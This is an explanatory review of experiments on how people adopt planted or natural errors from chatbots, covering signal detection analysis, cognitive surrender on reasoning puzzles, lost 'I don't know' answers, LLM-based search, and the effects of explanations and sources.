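Suppose a warning lowers the hit rate to 68% and the false alarm rate to 51%. Adoption of wrong answers has fallen by 29 points, but people are no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, since sensitivity is still 0.44. Only the bias has changed, to −0.25, because the warning has made people more suspicious of correct and wrong answers alike.

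*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models, offers a rule of thumb. If hits and false alarms rise together, the likely cause is bias, while fewer hits with more false alarms suggest a loss of sensitivity. The rule is useful for interpreting the results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The higher score therefore isn't evidence that people had become better at recognising errors.

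Few researchers have applied this method to planted chatbot errors. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) did so in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, and found that people who took a difficult quiz with a polite chatbot were modestly more sensitive to its false answers than people with a neutral one. The polite chatbot's users also had a more "conservative" bias, but the meaning of that word depends on what the researcher treats as the signal. If the signal is a false answer, a conservative person is slow to call answers false and so accepts more answers.

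The method works poorly in short experiments. A participant who accepts all four correct answers has a hit rate of 100%, for which the z-score is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so the rate becomes 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction makes the calculation possible, but four trials still give little information about one person.

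People can also accept an answer more because of their own view than because of the chatbot. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats the tendency to accept information that fits what one already thinks as a third factor, separate from sensitivity and bias. Of the 48 false alarms for the coat, 30 came from people whose first answer was already £200.

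### Many trials from the same people

In most of these experiments, each person answers several questions. The 238 people with a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment each worked on seven puzzles, which makes 1,666 trials. These trials aren't independent, because someone who has followed the chatbot on six puzzles will probably follow it on the seventh too, so the seventh adds little evidence.

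For estimating an average rate, a standard rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is how strongly one person's trials resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With seven trials per person and a ρ of 0.3, a value invented for illustration, the divisor is 2.8. The 1,666 trials would then be equivalent to about 595 independent ones, and an analysis that ignored this would give a margin of error about 40% too small.

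Trials on the same question also resemble each other, because some questions are harder than others. Jones and colleagues chose questions for each participant based on that person's confidence, so some questions came up much more often than others. A difference between two groups could partly reflect which questions each group got.

Mixed-effects models deal with both problems. For a yes-or-no outcome such as adoption, the model has this form:

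Log-odds of adoption = overall level + effect of the condition + this person's tendency + this question's tendency

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an adoption rate of 80% means odds of 4. The model estimates how much people and questions vary, and the test of whether the condition made a difference accounts for this variation. Shaw and Nave also let the effect of a wrong chatbot answer vary between people and between puzzles, because some people are easier to mislead and some mistakes are more tempting.

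These statistical models need enough data. Jones and colleagues had to drop the question term from one test with 40 trials, probably because the chatbot had persuaded participants in 95% of them, leaving too few failures to tell which questions were harder.

Changes in odds are easy to misread as changes in the number of correct answers. Shaw and Nave report that the odds of a correct answer were about 14 times lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but accuracy fell by a little more than half, from 71.0% to 31.5%.

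## Reasoning puzzles and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave posted their preprint on 11 January 2026. It covers three preregistered experiments, in which 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. The first is the laboratory experiment with the 79.8% adoption rate. In the other two, Shaw and Nave tested whether a time limit makes people follow wrong answers more often, and whether payment and feedback make them do so less often. They also proposed a theory in which AI acts as a third system of human thought, and critics have mostly challenged this theory rather than the data.

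### Puzzles that are easy to check

The Cognitive Reflection Test separates the answer that comes to mind first from the answer a person reaches by thinking. Psychologists often describe the difference using two "systems", which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 produces the answer 10 cents. A person using System 2 can rule that out in a few seconds by adding up the prices, but many people never check.

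This makes the test useful for planting errors. Nearly anyone can reject a wrong answer by adding $1.10 and 10 cents, whereas thinking won't help someone who can't remember the colour of a football kit. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles because many people have already seen the best-known ones.

The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The hidden instruction applied only to the puzzle on the page, and the chatbot responded normally to anything else.

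### Confidence with and without the chatbot

At the end of the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. People with the chatbot averaged 77.0 and people without it 65.3, a difference of 11.7 points. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Averaged across trials with right and wrong chatbot answers, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, about 5 points more than the 45.8% for people without it.

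Confidence also depended little on how many wrong answers the chatbot was set to give. Shaw and Nave estimated that it fell by about one point for each extra wrong-answer trial, which was too small a drop to distinguish from zero. Participants who got five such trials evidently had little idea that they had done worse than those who got two.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment had 485 participants, some in the laboratory and some on Prolific. Everyone had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which came at a random point and served as the unaided baseline. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and a late answer counted as wrong.

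Shaw and Nave expected the 30-second time limit to make people rely on the chatbot more, but it didn't. Participants consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of trials with the limit and 53.9% without. When the chatbot was wrong, those who had consulted it followed its answer 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds, which may be why hurried participants didn't consult it more often.

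The time limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct chatbot answers more than offset the effect of the time limit, at least for people who chose to use the chatbot.

In a later analysis that pooled all the experiments, Shaw and Nave concluded that time pressure did increase surrender, but its main effect seems to have been that more people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer without finding the right one. Under time pressure, the share of wrong chatbot answers that people overrode correctly fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while the share they overrode with another wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Adoption can therefore have risen by only about 4 points.

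### Payment and feedback

The third experiment had 450 participants from Prolific. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. When participants asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, those with the bonus and feedback overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other group.

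The table compares the groups that had a chatbot in the three experiments. The unaided figure for the first experiment comes from a separate group that had no chatbot. The last two columns include only trials on which the participant consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and group | Unaided accuracy | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
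| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People in the last row followed right answers slightly more often than the group in the row above, and wrong answers much less often. General suspicion can't produce that pattern, because it would lower both rates. The group with the bonus and feedback was much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was about 1.2 (1.42 − 0.19), compared with about 0.3 (1.16 − 0.84) for the group without them.

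However, there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the accuracy loss from wrong chatbot answers. Without them, accuracy was 42.4% unaided and 30.7% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of 11.7 points. With them, it was 64.2% and 45.5%, a loss of 18.7 points. The bonus and feedback made people better at the puzzles, so they had more correct answers to lose when the chatbot was wrong. But each participant solved only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between the two losses could easily be chance.

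The design can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback. A participant who copies the chatbot's answer and immediately learns that it was wrong might start checking its answers even without a bonus.

### How often people followed, across all three experiments

Shaw and Nave then pooled the experiments, including an extra online sample of 81 people from the first one. In trials where participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

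The results were consistent in the groups with no time limit, bonus or feedback, where people who asked the chatbot adopted its planted errors between 74.6% and 80.0% of the time. But the same two researchers ran all the experiments, with the same model and the same seven puzzles. As far as public records show, the paper has not appeared in a journal, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiments. The nearest independent evidence is the high switching rate that Jones and colleagues found, but their study isn't a replication because their chatbot often argued for the correct option.

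### Who follows wrong answers

After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants answered three questions on trust in AI and five on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition with statements such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much".

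All three measures predicted what people did with a wrong answer. If someone with average scores adopts four wrong answers for every one they override correctly, then based on the pooled results, an otherwise similar person with trust one standard deviation higher would adopt about 17. That number would be about 1.8 for someone with need for cognition one standard deviation higher, and about 1.5 for someone with fluid intelligence one standard deviation higher.

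Trust was the most consistent of the three predictors, and in the second experiment it was the only one that reliably predicted whether people who consulted the chatbot would follow it. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. Consulting it less may be the main reason this group avoided wrong answers.

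Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI after the puzzles, so using the chatbot could have raised people's trust, rather than trust leading them to adopt errors. Someone who has just used a chatbot for six puzzles, and doesn't know that half its answers were wrong, may well say they trust AI.

Skill at reasoning puzzles would explain the fluid intelligence result more simply than resistance to AI. People who do well on fluid intelligence tests also tend to do well on these puzzles, so they are more likely to know the right answer already when they read the wrong one. Measuring each person's unaided skill on similar puzzles would help separate scepticism from ability, but one unaided puzzle per person is too few.

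### The System 3 theory

Shaw and Nave explain their results with Tri-System Theory, in which they add a System 3 to the intuitive System 1 and the deliberate System 2. System 3 is reasoning done by an AI, outside the brain, that a person can call on. They argue that it is more than a tool like a calculator, because it takes part in a person's reasoning and can replace it.

The theory describes several routes to an answer. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, they would look like this:

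- **Intuition:** the person thinks of 10 cents and types it.
- **Deliberation:** the person notices that 10 cents doesn't add up and works out 5 cents.
- **Cognitive offloading:** the person gets the chatbot's help with part of the problem but keeps judging whether its reply makes sense.
- **Cognitive surrender:** the person glances at the puzzle, asks the chatbot and accepts its answer without checking.
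- **Autopilot:** the person pastes the puzzle into the chatbot without thinking about it at all.

People can also combine routes, such as by checking an answer and then adopting it. Over time, repeated use of a chatbot might change which answers feel intuitive.

The two researchers argue that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work. The experiments show that a chatbot can change people's answers to seven puzzles when it is on the same page, which doesn't establish the broader claim.

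### Did people stop thinking?

Shaw and Nave count every adopted error as surrender and every correct override as offloading, but adoption rates can't show whether people stopped deliberating. A participant who studies the chatbot's explanation, tries the algebra, makes a mistake and agrees with the wrong answer of 10 cents counts as having surrendered. Another who ignores the reply and works out the correct answer of 5 cents counts as having offloaded, even though they did all the work themselves.

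The tempting planted answers make the problem worse, because many participants may have had the same answer in mind before asking. The Cognitive Reflection Test was already measuring failure to check such answers before chatbots existed. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), whose results *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) uses for comparison, found that 455 people without a chatbot gave the tempting answer to similar puzzles 55% of the time. If Shaw and Nave's puzzles were about as tempting, the wrong replies raised that share from roughly 55% to 73.2%.

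The wrong-answer trials also can't show that the chatbot overrode anyone's intuition, because its answer usually matched the intuitive one. The right-answer trials can show this, because the chatbot contradicted the tempting answer. In the first experiment, people who asked it on those trials followed its answer 92.7% of the time. But that answer was correct and came with a short explanation, so a careful reader would have accepted it too.

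An unusual planted answer such as 7 cents, which a quick check would rule out, would make a better test. If most people still adopted it, the evidence for cognitive surrender would be much stronger.

Evidence about what people did before answering would also help show whether they surrendered. Shaw and Nave list shorter justifications and inflated confidence among the signs of surrender. They measured confidence, but the results in their main text include neither justifications nor the time people spent on each puzzle. Higher confidence isn't enough to show surrender, because someone who read a bad explanation closely and found it convincing would also feel more confident.

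Liu and colleagues did log their participants' actions during the tasks. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, the participants who relied most on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. This looks like surrender, but these participants also hesitated before accepting misinformation, so at least some of them had noticed that something might be wrong.

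The third experiment provides the strongest evidence that people could have thought harder. Participants were randomly assigned to receive a bonus and feedback or neither, so the two groups should have been about equally able. The group with the bonus and feedback adopted 57.7% of the wrong answers it read, compared with 80.0% in the other group. Many of the people who followed wrong answers could probably have caught them with more effort or more reason to doubt the chatbot. This supports the claim that they checked too little, but it doesn't show that they had stopped thinking or explain why the motivated group still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

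### Is this more than automation bias?

Shaw and Nave measured how often people acted on wrong automated advice, which researchers on automation bias already called a commission error. Yet Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with the particular errors of automation bias.

Shimabukuro (2026) makes this objection in a blog post written with the help of an AI model, arguing that the paper never gives a prediction that doesn't also follow from automation bias. Such a post carries little authority, but the paper itself supports the objection. Its main predictions are that people will often ask the chatbot, often adopt its answers, and do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Almost any theory in which people take advice predicts the same. Shimabukuro also points out that the experiments couldn't isolate autopilot, because the puzzles are designed to trigger an intuitive answer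 as soon as someone reads them.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that surrender isn't specific to machines. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without understanding the reasoning behind it does what Shaw and Nave's participants did, and philosophers have long called this epistemic deference. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues expect a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results.

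Nobody has tested this with Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A direct test would give everyone the same wrong answers and tell a random half of them that a person wrote the replies. Jones and colleagues instead asked participants whether they thought the adviser was a human or an AI model, but people who guess "human" may differ in other ways from people who guess "AI". The critics also have a competing theory to promote, System 0, in which AI filters and arranges information before a person starts to think about it. One of the studies they cite fits poorly with their prediction. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that interacting with AI amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did.

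Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also think the theory contradicts itself. They argue that people surrender to something outside themselves, so if they surrender to System 3, it can't be one of the mind's own systems. Shaw and Nave could answer that they place System 3 outside the brain from the start and are describing a person and a machine working together. That answer would remove the contradiction but make "System 3" sound more like a new name for an adviser.

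Some parts of the theory go beyond following bad advice, but the experiments didn't test them. One is the idea that repeated use of AI changes people's intuitions. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues claim that surrender, as Shaw and Nave describe it, ends when the consultation ends, but this overlooks the theory's long-term effect on intuitions. They cite a study by Vicente and Matute (2023) that suggests how to test for that effect. Participants who had worked on a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. With reasoning puzzles, a researcher could plant the same unusual mistake many times, take the chatbot away and see whether the mistake appears in people's unaided answers. If it did, ordinary learning from bad examples could still explain the result.

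Shaw and Nave also suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own, which is further from automation bias. A researcher could easily test this by showing participants their answers a week later and asking which ones they had worked out themselves.

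## Fact questions and information search

People can't work out the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, an animated film by Enzo d'Alò, as they can the price of the ball. If a chatbot gives them the wrong colour, they can usually reject it only if they remember something that conflicts with it or look it up elsewhere.

Careful reading sometimes helps people spot a planted error. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths, and planted the answer "Anopheles mosquito". Someone who has never heard of the Champawat tigress, the correct answer, can still notice that the question asks about one animal, while Anopheles is a group of mosquitoes. But careful reading doesn't help with their question about which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana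 has since overtaken it, so even someone who looks it up may find sources that disagree.

When people can neither work out nor remember an answer, the honest reply is "I don't know", but some experiments make it hard to tell when that is the case. In a follow-up experiment for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 604 people chose between two answers to each of eight hard questions, so anyone with no idea would agree with the chatbot about half the time by guessing.

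### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer in all five of their experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about films. They counted "I don't know", a blank response or random typing as suspension of judgment, but counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. They randomly gave some participants access to a chatbot's answers and compared this group with participants who had no access.

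In the last three experiments, about half the participants were also randomly assigned to a payment group, which earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Participants chose whether to ask the chatbot in every experiment except Study 4, where its answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no chatbot | "I don't know", chatbot | Correct, no chatbot | Correct, chatbot |
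|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812 people), no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people), no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people), no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

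The remaining answers were wrong. In Study 4 without payment, people answered 38% of the questions wrong without a chatbot and 92% wrong when they saw a chatbot's reply.

Marcoccia and colleagues don't report an adoption rate, but their results allow a rough estimate. If the 53 extra wrong answers per 100 questions came from the chatbot, people adopted its errors at least about half the time. The true rate may be much higher. Of the 18 recorded replies, one is correct under the researchers' answer key (that the turtle is green), and another (that the football team wears white with dark blue trim) could lead someone to write "white", which also counts as correct. A person who copied every reply would therefore get roughly 6% to 11% of the questions right. Participants got 7% right, which is consistent with near-total copying, although a mixture of copying and bad guesses could produce the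 same figure.

The chatbot also replaced answers that people would have got right. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points from a baseline of 27%, so almost three-quarters of the correct answers were lost. Some of this loss comes from the marking. The answer key for the question about Monica's vehicle accepts "a car", so a blind guess of "a car" was marked right, but the more specific answer "Fiat 500", copied from the chatbot, was marked wrong.

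Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, people who had no chatbot reported an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so on average they judged their knowledge well. People with the chatbot reported 75.9 and got 10% right. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which could explain why even those without a chatbot declined to answer less often than in the other experiments.

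### Payment and unrequested advice

Under the payment rule, declining a question earns nothing, while giving an answer that has probability p of being right earns 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) dollars on average, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above one half. People with the chatbot and payment in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them probably expected to gain by answering. Under the same rule in Study 4, however, people who saw the chatbot's replies would have lost about 39 cents each on average, compared with 4 cents for people without it.

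Payment made people somewhat more careful with the chatbot. In Study 2, they asked it about an average of 4.93 of the six questions with payment, compared with 5.44 without it. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule accompanied every question, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In Study 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the chatbot's replies, yet payment still doubled their accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some must have rejected answers they would otherwise have accepted. Payment didn't improve accuracy among people without a chatbot in Studies 3 and 4, which suggests it worked mainly by making people more suspicious of the chatbot rather than by improving their memory.

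Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people answer "I don't know" more often, and that having a chatbot would weaken this effect. They found no sign of the weakening in any of the three experiments. Payment raised "I don't know" answers by at most 9 points, and even paid participants with a chatbot gave them far less often than unpaid participants without one.

Showing the advice automatically made little difference to how often people declined. Without payment, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1% in Study 4, compared with 32% to 2% in Study 3. The effect therefore doesn't require people to choose to consult a chatbot, which matters because many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results.

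### What an adviser that is nearly always wrong can show

The chatbot was so rarely right that better knowledge can't explain why people said "I don't know" less often. The same drop would have been good if the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, because people who get an answer from a reliable source should stop saying "I don't know".

Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open but suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply. Their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that people believed the chatbot and kept the same threshold. If the threshold had fallen, people should have given many answers they felt unsure about, yet their average confidence was 75.9. Comparing the least confident answers people gave with and without the chatbot would help to separate the explanations.

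They also contrast their results with older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. The people in that research usually had an opinion before they got the advice. A participant who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* has no opinion about Monica's car, so the chatbot's strong influence is less surprising than the comparison makes it seem. The lost correct answers are better evidence of excessive deference, since at least some of those people would have done better alone.

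The experiments included too few correct replies to show whether people can tell good answers from bad ones. They also didn't include the same wrong answers from a person or a web page, so they don't establish that AI advice affects people differently from advice from those sources.

### Choosing a car with a language model

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to everyday searching. Participants chose which of two SUVs was better for a delivery business, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length when the rear seats were folded down. The researchers randomly assigned 90 American crowdworkers to use either a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which replied in sentences, or an ordinary search engine, which returned links. Each participant compared five pairs of SUVs and had to search at least once for each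 pair.

The researchers used an error that GPT-3.5 already made instead of planting one. They found that it often gave the wrong cargo space for the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, apparently because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. This made the car with more cargo space appear to have less. They tested a range of likely questions in advance, then put this car in every participant's fifth task.

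On the first four tasks, people using the language model chose correctly about as often as people using ordinary search (95% and 92%). On the fifth, 47% of language model users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search users. Over all five tasks, language model users took about half as long, 1.6 minutes per task compared with 3.4.

The 47% overstates how well people resisted errors. Of the 51 people with the language model, 27 got a wrong reply, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 chose the right car, but they had all received accurate replies and so had no error to catch. Among people who made a single search, most of those who got a wrong reply had pasted the whole question into the tool, while those who got a right reply had tended to reword it. All 11 people who made four or more searches got accurate replies.

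Nobody who got a wrong reply reworded the question or looked up a measurement separately. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so the people who were wrong seem not to have known it. However, the adoption rate of 27 out of 27 comes from a small group, and people ended up in that group partly because of how they searched. Spatharioti and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have thought their job was to report the tool's answer.

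### Colouring doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visible sign of doubt would make people check. They coloured each measurement in the replies red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less when writing it, and green if the probability was higher. They randomly assigned 120 people to see both colours, only red or no colours.

The researchers partly arranged the errors in this experiment. They put the true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every search except the first in the third and final task. On that search the model could make its own mistake, but anyone who searched again would get a reply based on the correct figures.

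On the third task, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the replies were misleading them. Accuracy was 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

The colours also led people to check mainly where it was needed. Among participants who saw colours and began by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 made a useful follow-up search on the second task, where the first reply was usually right, compared with 15 of 31 on the third. Only 2 of the 19 similar participants without colours followed up on either task. If the colours had just made people more suspicious in general, checking would have increased about equally on both tasks.

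This result is promising, but the experiment made checking unusually effective. In ordinary use, the same model may repeat its mistake when asked a second question. The colours also help only if the model gives low probabilities to its errors, and Spatharioti and colleagues warn that these probabilities don't always track accuracy. Even under these favourable conditions, more than four in ten people shown the colours chose the wrong car.

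### Checking with other sources

Yazan and colleagues showed 199 participants from Prolific a chatbot's answers to six multiple-choice questions. Three of the answers were wrong, and participants could check the answers anywhere they liked. The researchers used a browser extension to record which web pages people visited, whereas earlier researchers had often relied on participants to say whether they had looked elsewhere.

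Wrong answers still misled people who could have checked them. Some participants checked regardless of the question and others never did, and their existing trust in chatbots explained this better than anything about the answer. If people check out of habit, they won't focus their checks on wrong answers. Some will spend time confirming correct answers, while others will miss even very odd errors because they never check.

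Consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. This doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better check, since people chose their own sources and may have used web search for the questions they found hardest. Planting errors also favours the second chatbot, which is likely to contradict an error that exists only in the experimenter's chatbot. If the error were natural, a second chatbot trained on similar text might repeat it.

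Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues had a search page beside the chat window. When those who relied most on the chatbot doubted a reply, they tended to ask it follow-up questions and then accept what it had told them. Those who relied on it least worked more independently after verifying a reply, and often edited text after pasting it.

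### ChatGPT, fellow students and experts

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) tested whether 87 students at the University of Osaka would follow a person as readily as a chatbot. The students read 30 Japanese news articles written by people, an older language model or both. They estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, and then gave a second estimate. The study is about detecting "deepfake news", but the students weren't judging whether the news was true.

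On average, students moved 59% of the way towards ChatGPT's estimate and 33% of the way towards another student's (weights of advice of 0.592 and 0.326). The two sources were almost equally accurate, missing the true percentage by about 28 points on average. This is evidence that the source of advice affects how much influence it has.

However, the two groups saw different estimates, so the estimates themselves could have contributed to the difference. People may also think an AI is especially good at recognising AI-written text.

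In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added advice from linguists. The students moved 55% of the way towards the linguists' estimates, 51% towards ChatGPT's and 32% towards those of earlier students, even though the linguists' estimates were the least accurate of the three. The linguists weren't paid for accuracy, so this is a poor test of their ability, but the students didn't know that when they weighed the advice.

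### The studies side by side

The last column contains different measures, so it does not rank the experiments. The figures for Marcoccia and colleagues are for unpaid participants.

| Study | Task | Share of wrong answers | Optional or forced advice | Baseline without the chatbot | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | Film details | Nearly all | Optional | 28% correct, 32% "I don't know" | No direct rate; 88% of questions answered wrongly, compared with about 40% without a chatbot |
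| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | Film details | Nearly all | Forced | 27% correct, 35% "I don't know" | No direct rate; 92% answered wrongly, compared with 38% without a chatbot |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Choosing between two cars | Selected error in 1 of 5 tasks, for some wordings | Forced (at least one search) | 93% correct with ordinary search | 27 of 27 people who got a wrong reply |
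| Spatharioti and colleagues, second experiment | Choosing between two cars | Often the first reply in 1 of 3 tasks | Forced (language-model search only) | None | No direct rate; 74% chose wrongly without colours, 42% to 47% with them |
| Yazan and colleagues | Multiple-choice facts | 3 of 6 | Forced, with other sources allowed | None | Overreliance persisted despite access to other sources |
| Fu and Hanaki, main experiment | Estimating how much of an article is human-written | None planted; advice missed by 28 points on average | Forced, after a first answer | First estimates missed by about 29 points | Moved 59% of the way to ChatGPT's estimate, 33% to a student's |

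### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

None of the chatbots in these studies answered questions on behalf of an organisation. People also look for facts through the chatbots of airlines, hospitals, universities and employers, which Blanchard and colleagues call organisation-backed advisers. Their review gives no rate for how often people adopt errors from these chatbots, because few studies have directly examined how people respond to such errors.

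In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website, but a customer who thinks the airline has already answered has little reason to look for it.

A company's name on a chatbot, or advertising that presents the chatbot as reliable, could make people trust it more. Blanchard and colleagues consider both possibilities, but few studies have tested how branding affects whether people adopt a chatbot's errors. A researcher could test this by planting the same error about a refund policy in every participant's chat and showing the company's logo to a random half.

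People who use a chatbot to find facts don't necessarily adopt its answers at high rates. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. People with a language model's help identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources, although the models alone scored 94.9%. Some participants may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it because they left out details the model needed, but the final answers alone don't show which happened.

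## Explanations, sources and tone

People often call chatbot answers "fluent", a word that can cover ease of reading, length, supporting reasons and social tone. Each of these could make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong price for the coat, £200. It could use plain or tangled sentences, and write a single line or a whole paragraph. It could also justify the price by claiming that a 20% rise and a 20% cut cancel out, or start with "Great question!"

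To measure the effect of one feature, a researcher has to change it while keeping the answer and the other features the same. This is difficult because adding a reason or a compliment also makes the reply longer. Kim and colleagues varied supporting reasons by deleting the explanation from a reply, which also cut it from a paragraph to a sentence. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did much the same with news headlines in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). Yazan and colleagues varied warmth and Pak and colleagues varied politeness, but both also made their replies longer. Ease of reading got the weakest test in these experiments, because Danry and colleagues scored how easy their explanations were to read but didn't assign easier and harder versions at random.

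### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions, and asked them to think aloud. Each person got a general question, a health or legal question and a maths question, none of which they could already answer. The mistakes in this study were ChatGPT's own rather than planted.

ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13. Participants agreed with 33 of the right replies and 9 of the wrong ones. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was mistaken. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, and in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

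Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT had been wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT gave the wrong board size, and the participant believed it until a source showed otherwise. Contradictions also made people wary. For example, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that both cities had hosted twice.

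These numbers are too small to prove anything. Kim and colleagues used them to choose what to test next.

### Explanations and sources in a controlled experiment

For the main experiment, the researchers turned facts from two National Geographic children's books into 32 two-option questions and tried them on 50 people. They kept 12 that fewer than half of these people got right. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it doesn't).

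Each participant then answered eight questions, each with a reply from the fictional chatbot Theta. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong. In each set of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added a paragraph of explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. The type of reply for each question was chosen at random. Participants could open the links but weren't supposed to search the web themselves, and they didn't learn whether their answers were right.

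The table shows the share of participants who chose Theta's answer. Everyone saw a reply, so the rates cover all trials of each type. The last column shows the sensitivity (d′) calculated from the two rates.

| Theta's reply | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
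| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

There was no group without a chatbot, but in the earlier trial more than half the people chose the wrong option on each of these questions. Many participants would therefore have given Theta's wrong answer anyway. The wrong options were more believable than the right ones, which is also why two of the sensitivities are negative.

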